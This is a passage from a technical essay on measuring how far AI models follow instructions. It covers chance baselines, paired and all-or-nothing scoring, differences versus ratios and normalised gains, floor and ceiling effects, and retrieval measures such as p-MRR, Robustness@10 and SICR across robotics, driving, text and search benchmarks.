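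Robots can often complete such tasks without using the extra guidance, so Park and colleagues built a benchmark, SIMPLER-IN, in which the robot can't tell from the image what the instruction requires. In one task the robot must pick up a carrot by its green or orange end, and in another it must put a spoon on the near or far part of a towel. Each option is correct in half of the episodes. A robot that ignores the instruction and always grips the green end will therefore satisfy it in about 50% of its successful episodes.

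The publicly released models completed the carrot task in 55.0% of episodes and used the requested end in 54.5% of those successes. For the towel task, the figures were 50.8% and 52.5%. The 54.5% and 52.5% rates are close to the 50% baseline expected from a robot that ignored the instruction, but without that baseline they could be mistaken for partial instruction following. A single model's rate can be much further from 50% by chance. One model followed the towel instruction in 100% of its successes, but it succeeded only once in 24 attempts.

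The 50% figure assumes that the robot's default behaviour satisfies one of the two versions of the instruction. In the third task, an invisible barrier blocks one side of the carrot, and the instruction tells the robot which side is open. The robot passed over the barrier in every successful episode, so every model that completed the task scored 0%. The default path apparently satisfied neither version, which makes 50% the wrong chance level for this task.

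### Requiring success on both alternatives

SIMPLER-IN averages over episodes, so a robot that always does the same thing gets credit whenever the instruction happens to match. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) removes that credit by scoring episodes in pairs. A simulated car starts twice from the same situation with incompatible instructions, such as turning left and going straight on. The pair counts as a success only if the car follows the instruction both times. A system that always turns left therefore fails every pair, even though it succeeds in half of the runs.

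For paired success to rule out a system that ignores the instruction, the two success criteria must exclude each other, both runs must start identically apart from the instruction, and every random choice by the system and the simulator must come out the same in both. Such a system will then drive the same way in both runs, so it can satisfy at most one criterion.

A system that ignores the instruction can pass by luck if its random choices are independent between runs. Suppose it turns left with probability *p* and goes straight with probability 1 − *p*. Its chance of passing the pair is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 25% when *p* is one half. Giving both runs the same seed may not prevent this, because programs that run in parallel can use the random numbers in a different order. For text models, 25% is the safer baseline even without random sampling, since any change to the prompt can alter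 the output for reasons unrelated to the prompt's meaning.

The main test has 64 pairs of instructions in three wordings each, or 384 runs per system. Among the six main systems, LMDrive had the highest success rate on single instructions, 12.2%, but it never succeeded on both instructions in a pair. Two systems tied for the best paired score, 1.0%. In 93.2% of successful runs across the six systems, the run with the other instruction in the pair failed. You et al. take this as a sign that language only weakly controls the systems, and some of the examples support that interpretation. In reconstructions of real roads, for instance, one system had no collisions and a driving score of 97 out of 100, yet completed no pairs.

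The 93.2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the systems rarely succeeded at all. If each system's runs had succeeded independently at its own average rate, the six together would have completed about five of the 1,152 pairs, compared with the four they actually completed, and about 91% of successes would have lacked a counterpart. A system that understood every instruction but drove badly could produce similar numbers.

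Under looser checks, a system called SimLingo passed 35.9% of pairs. That is well above 25%, but the 25% limit doesn't apply to these checks. They don't require a drive to fail the opposite criterion, so one drive might pass both.

### Comparing with a method that never reads the instruction

An evaluator can separate a failure to follow instructions from a lack of skill by scoring the system's choice instead of the finished task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *MANIPSCOPE* with robots that must pick one of several objects. They replay each starting position once for every candidate object, changing only which object the instruction names, and record which object the robot moves first. The robot gets credit for a position only if it chooses correctly in every replay.

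The baseline is a hypothetical robot that picks objects at random without reading the instruction. It would choose correctly every time in 25% of positions with two candidates and 3.7% of positions with three, and its expected score over the ten scenes is 16%. Ten robot control models scored 3.9% overall on 1,000 positions. They scored below chance because they tended to move the same object first whatever the instruction. They did this in 68% of positions, compared with 33% expected from the random baseline.

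These favourites also show why the right instruction-blind method depends on the score. Always choosing the same object earns nothing when every instruction has to succeed, but it can do very well on a test with one fixed instruction. The robots succeeded 77.0% of the time in a scene where the target was always the smaller block, which they preferred, but only 1.2% of the time in one where the target was the block on the plate. A random chooser would be a weak baseline for the first scene, because a robot that always chose the smaller block would beat it easily.

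Li and colleagues then checked the other explanations. Nine of the ten models could do at least nine of the ten related training tasks in 70% or more of attempts, so lack of skill was an unlikely cause. An agent based on GPT-6 chose correctly under every instruction in 44 of 50 positions, which shows that the requests were clear enough to follow. It controlled the robot through different tools, so its score isn't directly comparable with those of the ten models. Averages also hide some real instruction following. LingBot-VA chose correctly in only 17 of 100 positions overall, but in all ten positions of a scene with three colours.

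### What stronger baselines cost

Running all 541 IFEval prompts with the instruction, without it, with irrelevant text and with the opposite instruction would take 2,164 responses instead of 541, and sampling each prompt ten times in every condition would take 21,640. The no-instruction condition often adds the fewest responses, because a single response can supply the baseline for every constraint on the same task. Sharma and colleagues needed only 25 articles to check 975 constraints. Opposite instructions need a separate run for each constraint, because each constraint has its own opposite, and in robotics and driving each run is a full simulation.

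Opposite instructions also create new difficulties, particularly negation. One pair in Language2Drive tells the car either to overtake a slow truck or not to overtake it. A system that overlooks the word "not" will fail half of this pair, even if it responds to the rest of the sentence. The benchmark reduces this risk by adding that the car should stay behind the truck, and many of its other pairs need no negation, such as parking in space B204 or B205. Text evaluators can also avoid negation by pairing "use lowercase" with "use capitals" instead of "do not use lowercase".

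Some constraints have no useful opposite. Models seldom write JSON unless asked, so telling them to avoid it would produce much the same responses as giving no instruction. Other constraints are much easier or harder to follow than their opposites. Almost any model can name the builder of the first artificial ice rink in fewer than 487 words, but to write more than 487, it has to find much more to say. If it fails, the evaluator learns something about its ability to write at length but little about whether it was following the original limit.

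## Differences, ratios and normalised gains

Once an evaluator has chosen a baseline, each model has two compliance rates, which the evaluator can combine into one number in several ways. The choice of method can change which model seems to respond more to an instruction. Suppose model A meets a requirement in 10% of responses without the instruction and 40% with it, while model B goes from 60% to 90%. In the table, *q* is the base rate and *p* is the compliance rate with the instruction, both as fractions between 0 and 1.

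| Measure | Formula | Model A (10% to 40%) | Model B (60% to 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | *p* − *q* | 30 points | 30 points |
| Ratio | *p* / *q* | 4 | 1.5 |
| Percentage improvement | 100 × (*p* − *q*) / *q* | 300% | 50% |
| Share of remaining room gained | (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*) | 33% | 75% |
| Change in log-odds | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Model A looks more responsive on two of these measures, model B on one, and they tie on the other two.

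### Which question each measure answers

The difference measures how many more responses comply. It is the uplift when the baseline omits the instruction. With 1,000 prompts per model, the instruction produces 300 more compliant responses from each.

The ratio shows the factor by which compliance changes, and the percentage improvement is that ratio minus 1, written as a percentage. Ratios make most sense when the baseline is a level the model should maintain, which is why some benchmarks of conflicting instructions divide the score under conflict by the score without it. The search score p-MRR also uses the ratio of a document's ranks in two conditions.

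The normalised gain is the fraction of non-compliance that disappears. Model A's violations fall from 90% to 60% of responses, a drop of one third, and model B's fall from 40% to 10%, a drop of three quarters. Percentage improvement measures the relative change in successes instead, so the two measures can easily favour different models.

The odds of compliance are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Model A's odds rise from 1 to 9 to 2 to 3, and model B's from 3 to 2 to 9 to 1. Both increase sixfold, a gain of ln 6, or 1.79, in log-odds. This gain measures the instruction's effect on compliance on an unbounded scale. The two gains are equal because B's rates mirror A's around 50%. A third model that went from 35% to 65% would also gain 30 percentage points but only 1.24 in log-odds, because log-odds change faster near 0% and 100%.

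The ratio is undefined when the base rate is zero, and the log-odds are undefined when either rate is 0% or 100%. A common fix for the log-odds is to add 0.5 to the counts of both successes and failures, but the result then depends on the size of the benchmark. With this fix, a perfect score has log-odds of 3.7 on 20 prompts and 6.0 on 200.

### How a low starting score inflates a percentage

Baxi (2025), in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, reports very large percentage improvements, in large part because the starting scores were low. Baxi asked nine models to explain eight concepts, such as recursion and photosynthesis, in exactly 35 words, using prompts of five lengths. Three language models judged how closely each response kept to the limit. In a follow-up with prompts of about 27 words, Baxi removed system-prompt phrases that encouraged comprehensive, detailed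 and helpful answers. Both conditions included the word limit, so the starting scores aren't base rates, but low starting scores inflate percentage improvements in the same way. The table shows three of the nine models.

| Model | Before | After | Difference | Percentage improvement | Share of remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1150% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 488% | 100% |
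| o3 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 245% | 100% |

All three models reach the same final score. gpt-oss-120b's percentage improvement is nearly five times that of o3, although its score rose only 1.3 times as much. Averaging such percentages gives the lowest starting scores even more influence. Baxi reports an average improvement of 598% across individual trials, whereas the nine models' mean score rose from 0.18 to 0.99, or by about 440%.

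The sample is also small, with eight responses per model in each condition and 72 pairs in total. If the judges had rated one of gpt-oss-120b's original responses 1.6 points higher out of ten, the model's starting score would have been 0.10 and its improvement would have been 900%.

The starting scores are questionable. Elsewhere the paper reports mean compliance for prompts of this length as 6.54 out of 10, or about 0.65, and a rise from there to 0.99 would be an improvement of only about 50%. The methods and results sections also list different models. Baxi describes a 24-word response as nearly perfect, though it would score only 4 or 5 out of 10 under the judges' rubric. The new system prompt probably helped, since scores rose in 71 of the 72 trials, but the paper is poor evidence of how much.

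### Dividing by the remaining room

In education research, the *normalised gain* is the number of points a class gained divided by the number it could have gained. It accounts for starting scores, since a class that starts at 80% can't gain as many points as one that starts at 30%. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial Achievement Spectrum* (2026) traces the measure to Hake, who compared more than 6,000 students in introductory mechanics courses. Hake found much larger normalised gains in courses with interactive teaching than in traditional ones.

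*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to agent skills, packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a coding agent can load for a task. The study ran 18 combinations of a model and an agent program on 87 tasks, with and without suitable skills. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. The table shows four of the combinations, with ratios and log-odds calculated from the published pass rates.

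| Model and agent program | Without skills | With skills | Difference | Ratio | Normalised gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 points | 1.79 | 38.1% | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 points | 1.69 | 38.7% | 1.01 |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 points | 1.93 | 20.5% | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 points | 1.31 | 32.6% | 0.66 |

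Of the 18 combinations, GLM 5.1 gained the most in points and log-odds, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest normalised gain, and MiniMax M2.7 had the highest ratio. GPT-5.5 in OpenHands ranks twelfth by points but fifth by normalised gain. These figures probably overstate the effect of skills on tasks in general, because the benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the two conditions.

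The mean of several normalised gains can also differ from the normalised gain calculated from the mean scores. Models A and B have a mean normalised gain of 54%, but their mean compliance rate rises from 35% to 65%, which is a normalised gain of 46%. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial Achievement Spectrum* credits Bao with showing the same discrepancy between the mean of students' individual gains and the gain of the class average. The discrepancy is small in SkillsBench, where the mean of the 18 separate gains is 25.5% and the gain calculated from the average pass rates is 25.1%.

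If the instruction never prevents compliance, the normalised gain is the share of failing prompts that the instruction repaired. Otherwise, it is lower than that share. In the earlier example with rates of 65% and 80%, the normalised gain is 43%, but the instruction could have repaired anywhere from 43% to 100% of the failing prompts.

A single fall from a high starting score can also produce a negative normalised gain large enough to dominate an average. A rise from 60% to 90% is a normalised gain of 75%, but a fall from 90% to 60% is a normalised gain of −300%, because the 30-point loss is divided by the 10 points that remained above the starting score.

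*FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that try to improve machine-learning code, uses a less volatile formula. It divides the improvement by the range between the best and worst possible scores and counts any loss as zero. For accuracy the range is 1, so improvements from 10% to 40% and from 60% to 90% would both score 0.30. Counting losses as zero can overstate an agent's average improvement, because an agent that gained ten points on half of its tasks and lost ten on the rest would average a gain of five.

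### Floors and ceilings

A *floor effect* occurs when scores are so close to the minimum that a change barely shows, and a *ceiling effect* is the same problem near the maximum. A model with a base rate of 98% can't have an uplift above two percentage points, however well it follows instructions. The table shows what happens when an instruction always multiplies the odds of compliance by six, as it did for models A and B.

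| Base rate | Rate with the instruction | Difference | Ratio | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 4.7 points | 5.7 | 5% |
| 10% | 40% | 30 points | 4.0 | 33% |
| 50% | 85.7% | 35.7 points | 1.7 | 71% |
| 90% | 98.2% | 8.2 points | 1.09 | 82% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 points | 1.01 | 83% |

Although the push is the same in every row, the difference is largest when the starting success rate is near the middle, the ratio when it is low, and the normalised gain when it is high. Normalised gains are especially unreliable when the starting rate is close to 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% closes half of the remaining gap, but on a benchmark of 100 prompts it amounts to one more successful response, which is within the standard error.

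A ceiling can also be mistaken for resistance, because a model that already shows a behaviour has little room to show more of it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) allows for this in an audit of personality traits in open models. It classes a trait as "natural" if it scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering adds ten points or fewer. The rule is rough, because a trait that goes from 70 to 75 still has 25 points of room, and resistance may partly explain the small gain.

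All-or-nothing scores are prone to floor effects. In *SkillForgeBench*, for example, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) evaluated eight agents on 842 tasks and found that skills raised the average share of checks passed by similar amounts for all of them, between 5.1 and 7.4 points. But the share of tasks on which every check passed rose by 19.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and only 5.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5. They conclude that stronger agents are better at turning skills into completed tasks.

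All-or-nothing scoring could produce this pattern by itself. If a task has ten independent checks, raising the pass rate on each from 90% to 95% adds 25 points to the score, while raising it from 70% to 75% adds only 3. Haiku may have benefited just as much from the skills but still failed at least one check on most tasks. Even so, the larger gain is real for a user who needs every requirement met.

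### Prompt steerability indices

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure that accounts for each model's unsteered behaviour. The researchers tested six Llama, Granite and Phi models on 32 traits, such as agreeableness and political liberalism. In the system prompt, they gave the model one or more statements that expressed a trait or its opposite and told it to treat them as its principles. They then asked yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say other statements about the same trait. The baseline used the same questions without the principles.

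The answers give each model a profile, which is a probability distribution for how likely it is to express the trait. Call the baseline profile *B* and the steered profile *S*. *H* is the profile the model would have if every answer expressed the trait, and *L* is the profile if every answer expressed the opposite. The prompt steerability indices for raising and lowering the trait are:

- γ⁺ = (W(*B*, *H*) − W(*S*, *H*)) / W(*H*, *L*)
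- γ⁻ = (W(*B*, *L*) − W(*S*, *L*)) / W(*H*, *L*)

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In the first index, W(*B*, *H*) is the distance to *H* before steering and W(*S*, *H*) is the distance left afterwards.

If each profile is a single rate, the first index reduces to the ordinary difference. The room before steering is then 1 − *q*, the room afterwards is 1 − *p*, and W(*H*, *L*) is 1, so the index is (1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*), or *p* − *q*. Models A and B would both score 0.30. Miehling and colleagues describe the indices as relative to a model's capacity for steering, but they divide by the full range, W(*H*, *L*). Dividing by the room before steering, W(*B*, *H*), would give the normalised gain, with scores of 0.33 for A and 0.75 for B.

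With one statement in the prompt, Llama-3-8B moved an average of 0.22 towards the traits and 0.56 away from them. Granite-7B moved only 0.05 and 0.16. More advanced models generally moved further and needed fewer statements, though extra statements sometimes reduced the effect. Models also tended to move less towards a trait than away from it.

A ceiling explains part of this asymmetry. Without steering, the six models scored between 0.86 and 0.99 on agreeableness, so a prompt could raise their scores by at most 0.14 but lower them by far more. The political traits allow a rough check. Llama-3.1-8B's baseline scores for political liberalism and conservatism average 0.76, which leaves 0.24 of room above and 0.76 below. Steering raised its scores on these traits by 0.16 and lowered them by 0.51, about two thirds of the room in each direction. By the same calculation, Llama-3-8B's scores moved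 through 80% of the room above and 64% of the room below, which reverses the asymmetry.

Miehling and colleagues attribute the models' limited steerability both to skewed baselines and to unequal resistance in the two directions, but their indices can't separate the two causes. They also caution that a model's yes-or-no answers may not reliably predict what it writes freely. The models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

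### Steerability as a slope

Work on activation steering often defines steerability as a slope instead. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) proposed the definition, and Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, apply it to six models and 38 datasets. A steering vector has an adjustable strength, λ, and the 2024 paper used seven values from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, the researchers measure how much the model prefers the answer that shows the behaviour:

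*m* = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(opposite answer)

A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers average *m* over the prompts at each strength and fit a straight line to the averages. The slope of this line is the steerability, and a negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

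If the model has only two possible answers, *m* is the log-odds of choosing the first, so the slope is the change in log-odds per unit of strength. Models A and B would both have a slope of 1.79 if strength were 0 without the instruction and 1 with it, and every prompt had the same odds. The baseline affects only the height of the line, so a model's existing preference for a behaviour does not raise its slope. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore interpret the slope as responsiveness beyond the model's baseline preference.

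The slope also captures changes that a compliance rate misses. If a model prefers the wrong answer by 5 logits and steering reduces that gap to 2, *m* rises by 3. If the model always gives its preferred answer, it will still be wrong, so its compliance rate will not change.

A single slope is a good summary only if the response to steering is nearly linear. A behaviour that became more common at moderate strengths and less common at high ones could have a slope near zero. Slopes are also hard to compare between vectors, because the same λ changes the activations more when the vector is longer. An average slope can also hide variation between prompts. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, points out that steering can have a negligible or opposite effect on individual samples even when the average effect is positive.

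Written instructions rarely have an adjustable strength. The closest equivalent is the number of statements in Miehling and colleagues' prompts, but a second statement that means nearly the same as the first may add very little.

### What the corrections assume

Each measure assumes something about how an instruction's effect would transfer to another base rate. Suppose model D complies 80% of the time without the instruction, and an evaluator uses model A's results to predict its compliance rate with the instruction. Adding 30 points gives 110% and multiplying by 4 gives 320%, both impossible. Repairing a third of the failures gives 87%, and adding 1.79 to the log-odds gives 96%. The evaluator can't tell from model A's two rates which of these predictions is better. That would require results at several base rates, which the evaluator could get by changing the number in a word limit.

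Comparing models with similar base rates avoids most of the problem. In SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenHands passed 45.7% of tasks without skills and GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 46.8%. Skills raised Claude's score by 8.4 points and GPT-5.5's by 19.7, and GPT-5.5 improved more on every measure defined above. The choice of formula therefore can't explain why GPT-5.5 gained more, but the model or the agent program could.

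When base rates differ widely, publishing both rates lets readers calculate whichever measure they need. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to report both absolute and normalised gains with confidence intervals, but they have not yet published results.

No formula for calculating gains can correct for a weak baseline. When Kung and Peng tuned T5 on one example per task, the normalised gain on classification was 35% against the untuned model but less than 1% against random guessing.

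## Search benchmarks that compare rankings

In search, an evaluator can measure more than whether a model passes or fails. A *retrieval model* scores each document by how well it fits a query and sorts the documents by score. If the user adds an instruction about which documents to prefer, the evaluator can compare each document's rank with and without the instruction.

Published measures of this movement can rank the same two models in opposite orders because they compare different things. On the InfoSearch benchmark, the search model Instructor-XL scores twice as high as GPT-4o on one measure, p-MRR, but far lower on two others.

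### How FollowIR changes the instruction

The p-MRR measure comes from Weller, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FollowIR*. The benchmark uses three collections from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of search tasks sponsored by the US standards institute NIST. Professional assessors judge the documents in these collections, using a written narrative for each query that defines what counts as relevant. One query asks how the Channel Tunnel has affected the British economy and way of life. Under its narrative, documents about long-term changes to economic policy are relevant, but those about the tunnel's cost and construction schedule are not. FollowIR gives these narratives to retrieval models as instructions.

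Two expert annotators then made each instruction more specific, so that roughly half of the relevant documents no longer qualified. A narrower instruction can't make new documents relevant, so the annotators only had to recheck the dozens or hundreds of previously relevant documents, instead of thousands. The benchmark has 104 queries. Each model ranks the same documents twice, once with the original instruction and once with the narrower one.

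*mFollowIR* (Weller, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to searches in Persian, Chinese and Russian. One of its instructions asks for articles about Teflon as a health risk. The original version allowed any use of Teflon, but the edited version requires the use to be related to chemicals. The baseline is therefore another instruction on the same topic. It is also similar in length, since editing added only about 60 characters to the English instructions, which originally averaged about 390.

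### The p-MRR formula

p-MRR looks only at the documents that the narrower instruction makes non-relevant. If a document has rank *R*ₒ with the original instruction and rank *R*ₙ with the new one, its score is:

- 1 − *R*ₒ / *R*ₙ if the document falls or stays where it was
- *R*ₙ / *R*ₒ − 1 if the document rises

Weller and colleagues write the formula with reciprocal ranks, hence the "MRR" (mean reciprocal rank) in the name, but the result is the same. A fall in rank is positive because the document no longer meets the instruction.

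| Original rank | New rank | p-MRR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.50 |

The benchmark averages these scores within each query and then across queries, and results tables usually multiply them by 100.

The score depends only on the ratio between a result's old and new ranks. A move from rank 1 to rank 2 therefore counts for more than a move from 99 to 100, as Weller and colleagues intended, but a fall from 50 to 100 counts as much as a fall from 1 to 2. Someone who reads the first ten results would notice only the fall from 1 to 2.

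The starting rank also limits the score. In a list of 1,000 documents, the maximum score is 0.95 for a document that starts at rank 50, 0.50 for one that starts at rank 500, and zero for one that starts last.

### What the models did

Weller and colleagues tested 24 models on FollowIR. The standard score in the table measures how well a model ranks relevant documents when it has the original instruction.

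| Model | Standard score | p-MRR |
|---|---|---|
| FollowIR-7B | 24.8 | +12.2 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 23.4 | +10.1 |
| Google Gecko | 25.3 | +2.3 |
| BM25 | 13.2 | −2.1 |
| OpenAI v3 Large | 25.3 | −2.7 |
| Instructor-XL | 20.9 | −2.8 |

Gecko and OpenAI's model have the same standard score, but one has a positive p-MRR score and the other a negative one. Weller and colleagues explain in the later paper that this can happen because relevant documents usually share many words with the instruction, so a model can find them by matching keywords while ignoring the instruction's conditions.

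BM25, an old formula that ignores meaning, helps test this explanation. It scores documents by the words they share with the query, weighted by how common each word is, so its p-MRR of −2.1 is a baseline for keyword matching on this benchmark. Ten of the other 23 models scored lower, including several trained with instructions.

Fifteen of the 24 models had a negative average, so they tended to raise documents they should have demoted. Keyword matching could produce this result. The Channel Tunnel narrative mentions construction schedules to exclude them, and a model that treats the narrative as a list of keywords will rank documents about construction schedules higher.

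The positive scores are small as well. FollowIR-7B, which Weller and colleagues trained on instructions of this kind, had the highest p-MRR, 12.2. A model would get about that score if it moved every newly non-relevant document from rank 22 to rank 25. Some documents may have fallen much further, but a user would barely notice the typical change.

The multilingual benchmark has 123 queries, each with a list of 1,000 documents. Most models again failed to change their rankings correctly. Models trained on English instructions did well when the instruction was in English and the documents were in another language, but did notably worse when the instruction was also in that language.

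### Documents that should have stayed in place

A positive p-MRR could also occur because the narrower instruction made the whole ranking worse, and neither benchmark rules this out. The documents that p-MRR tracks were all relevant to the original instruction, so a good model will have ranked them near the top, where they have much more room to fall than to rise.

As an extreme case, suppose a document ranks 5th of 1,000 with the original instruction, and the narrower instruction makes the model rank it at random. Its average p-MRR would be 0.97, close to the maximum. No serious search model is that erratic, but a milder loss of quality would also raise the score.

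This bias arises only if the new ranking is worse than the old one. If both rankings are equally noisy, a rise from 10 to 5 is as likely as a fall from 5 to 10, and their scores of −0.5 and 0.5 cancel out. Zero is then the right chance level, even for a model that ranks documents badly in both conditions.

The benchmark counts only newly non-relevant documents, although the documents that remain relevant would show whether the ranking had become worse. Suppose a document that remains relevant falls from rank 3 to rank 15, while a newly non-relevant one falls from rank 2 to rank 10. Both have a p-MRR of 0.8, so the model has not distinguished between them, but the benchmark still reports an excellent result. The standard score doesn't reveal the problem because it is calculated from the ranking with the original instruction.

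An evaluator could calculate the average p-MRR for each group of documents and subtract one from the other. This needs no further model runs because both rankings already exist, and each query in mFollowIR has five or six documents that remain relevant. A composite criterion could also require the documents that become irrelevant to fall in rank while those that remain relevant stay within a few places of their original ranks.

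### The worst result among several instructions

*INSTRUCTIR* (Oh et al., 2024) extended the comparison to about eight instructions per query, with 1,267 queries and 9,906 instructions in total. Each instruction describes the searcher, such as their job, situation or goals. GPT-4 wrote the instructions and then rewrote a passage to suit each one, so every instruction has its own target passage in a pool of about 16,000.

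The standard measure here is nDCG@10, which gives more credit the nearer the target is to the top. With a single target at rank *r*, it equals 1/log₂(*r* + 1) for the first ten places and zero below them. The score is 1.00 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.29 at rank 10. Robustness@10 takes the lowest nDCG@10 among each query's instructions and averages these minimums over all queries. If a model ranks the target first for seven of a query's eight instructions and eleventh for the other, the query's average nDCG@10 is 0.875, but it contributes zero to Robustness@10.

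Oh and colleagues don't compare these results with a method that ignores the instruction, but its score is easy to estimate. Suppose a search engine always finds the eight passages written for a query and ranks them first to eighth, in the same order for every instruction. One target is then at rank 1, another at rank 2, and so on down to rank 8. The last row of the table gives the resulting scores, with all figures multiplied by 100.

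| System | nDCG@10 | Robustness@10 |
|---|---|---|
| E5-mistral-7b-instruct | 86.3 | 55.4 |
| RepLLaMA | 87.6 | 52.6 |
| BM25 | 76.0 | 26.9 |
| Instructor-XL | 48.6 | 21.5 |
| ColBERT-v2.0 | 68.5 | 14.2 |
| Right topic, instruction ignored (calculated) | 49 | 32 |

The hypothetical engine has a higher Robustness@10 than BM25, ColBERT and Instructor-XL, even though it does not use the instruction. A Robustness@10 of 30 is therefore not evidence that a model follows instructions. E5-mistral and RepLLaMA score well above this level. BM25 and ColBERT are above it on average nDCG@10 but not on their worst instruction. Instructor-XL's nDCG@10 is almost the same as the hypothetical engine's.

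BM25's high average suggests that keywords help on this benchmark too. GPT-4 rewrote each passage to suit an instruction, so the passage and its instruction probably share words that the other seven passages lack. The Instructor models show that instruction training can make results worse. They started from the GTR models, the largest of which scored 75.2 on nDCG@10, compared with 48.6 for Instructor-XL. Oh and colleagues suspect that such models overfit to the short task descriptions they were trained on, such as a request to find a Wikipedia paragraph that answers the question.

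A stricter version would count a query as a success only if the model ranks the right passage first for every instruction. The engine that ignores instructions would then score zero. But this standard would be hard even for people. Human annotators picked the intended passage 76.5% of the time, so if their errors were independent, they would pick correctly for all eight instructions on only about 12% of queries.

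### InfoSearch's three conditions

InfoSearch, presented at ICLR in 2025, covers preferences about features other than a document's topic, such as its length, language or format. Each test case has a target document. The benchmark compares how this document ranks in the original condition, where the model receives only the query, with how it ranks under an instruction that favours it and under the opposite instruction.

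For example, if the query is how heat pumps work and the target document is a short explanation, the instruction might be to return short documents and the reversed instruction to return long ones. The target should move up the ranking with the original instruction and down with the reversed one.

SICR, the Strict Instruction Compliance Ratio, turns this expectation into a composite criterion. A test case passes only if four things are true together:

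1. The target's rank is better in the instructed condition than in the original one.
2. Its score is higher in the instructed condition than in the original one.
3. Its rank is worse in the reversed condition than in the original one.
4. Its score is lower in the reversed condition than in the original one.

SICR is the share of cases that pass. WISE, the Weighted Instruction Sensitivity Evaluation, is a graded version of this measure. It adds points for movement in the right direction and subtracts points for movement in the wrong direction, so the score can be negative.

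### Opposite verdicts on the same models

On InfoSearch, the three measures give these results for two of the models:

| Model | p-MRR | SICR | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor-XL | 30.4 | 2.7 | −29.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 32.1 | 33.5 |

Instructor-XL responds to instructions twice as strongly as GPT-4o according to p-MRR, but it almost never follows them according to SICR and does more harm than good according to WISE. Its p-MRR also differs greatly between benchmarks and was −2.8 on FollowIR.

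These measures address two objections to p-MRR. First, p-MRR gives the same credit for a given ratio of ranks anywhere in the list. Second, it compares only two rankings, so a document can move in the expected direction between them even though the model has failed to follow the instruction itself. The next table illustrates the second objection with four imaginary documents. It gives p-MRR for the fall from each of the other two ranks to the reversed rank, and it assumes that scores move in the same direction as ranks.

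| Original, instructed and reversed ranks | p-MRR, original to reversed | p-MRR, instructed to reversed | SICR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Pass |
| 2, 6, 12 | 0.83 | 0.50 | Fail |
| 5, 2, 4 | −0.20 | 0.50 | Fail |
| 1, 1, 12 | 0.92 | 0.92 | Fail |

The document in the second row drops in rank in both conditions. The model moved it from rank 2 to rank 6 even though the user asked for documents like it. Both versions of p-MRR are still positive because the opposite instruction moved it down further. A model that did this often would have a high p-MRR, a low SICR and a negative WISE, as Instructor-XL does. The published averages don't prove that Instructor-XL did this, but they fit this pattern better than the one in the last row, where the model never moves the document in the wrong direction.

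SICR is clearly the better measure for the second row. It is the worse measure for the last row, because the model ranked the target first when the user wanted it and far down when the user didn't.

### Cases that SICR cannot pass

A document that already ranks first can't rise, so it fails SICR however well the model follows instructions. If a model ranks 40% of the targets first in the original condition, its SICR can't exceed 60%. This limit is lower for models that are better at finding the target without help, which makes scores harder to compare across models. GPT-4o's 32.1 would be more than half of the possible score if its limit were 60%, but about a third if its limit were 95%. Publishing the share of targets that start in first place would let readers tell these cases apart.

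The two requirements on scores cause a separate problem, because a model's scores for different queries may not be comparable. Instructor-XL and many other retrieval models turn the query and each document into lists of numbers and score their similarity. Any text added to the query changes its numbers, and therefore its similarity to every document. Suppose the instruction lowers the target's similarity from 0.82 to 0.80, but lowers that of the document ranked above it from 0.84 to 0.75. The target rises from second place to first, and the user sees only the ranking, but the case fails because the target's score fell.

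BM25 can't pass any SICR case if the instruction is added to the query. It scores a document by summing over the words in the query, and common versions of the formula never give a word a negative weight. Adding the reversed instruction can therefore only raise the target's score or leave it unchanged, but SICR requires the score to fall. BM25 would probably have failed most cases anyway, but its SICR would be zero even if its rankings were right.

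Some language models have the opposite advantage. A *list-wise* ranker reads several documents together and writes out their order without scoring each one. SICR needs scores, and the obvious way to supply them is to derive them from the order, for example 1 for the top document and ½ for the next. A document's score then improves exactly when its rank does, so requirements 2 and 4 add nothing, and a list-wise ranker would face two requirements while Instructor-XL faced four. If GPT-4o's scores were derived from its rankings, part of its lead in SICR could come from the easier test. Evaluators can avoid the problem by using only the rank requirements for every model.

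### What chance would produce

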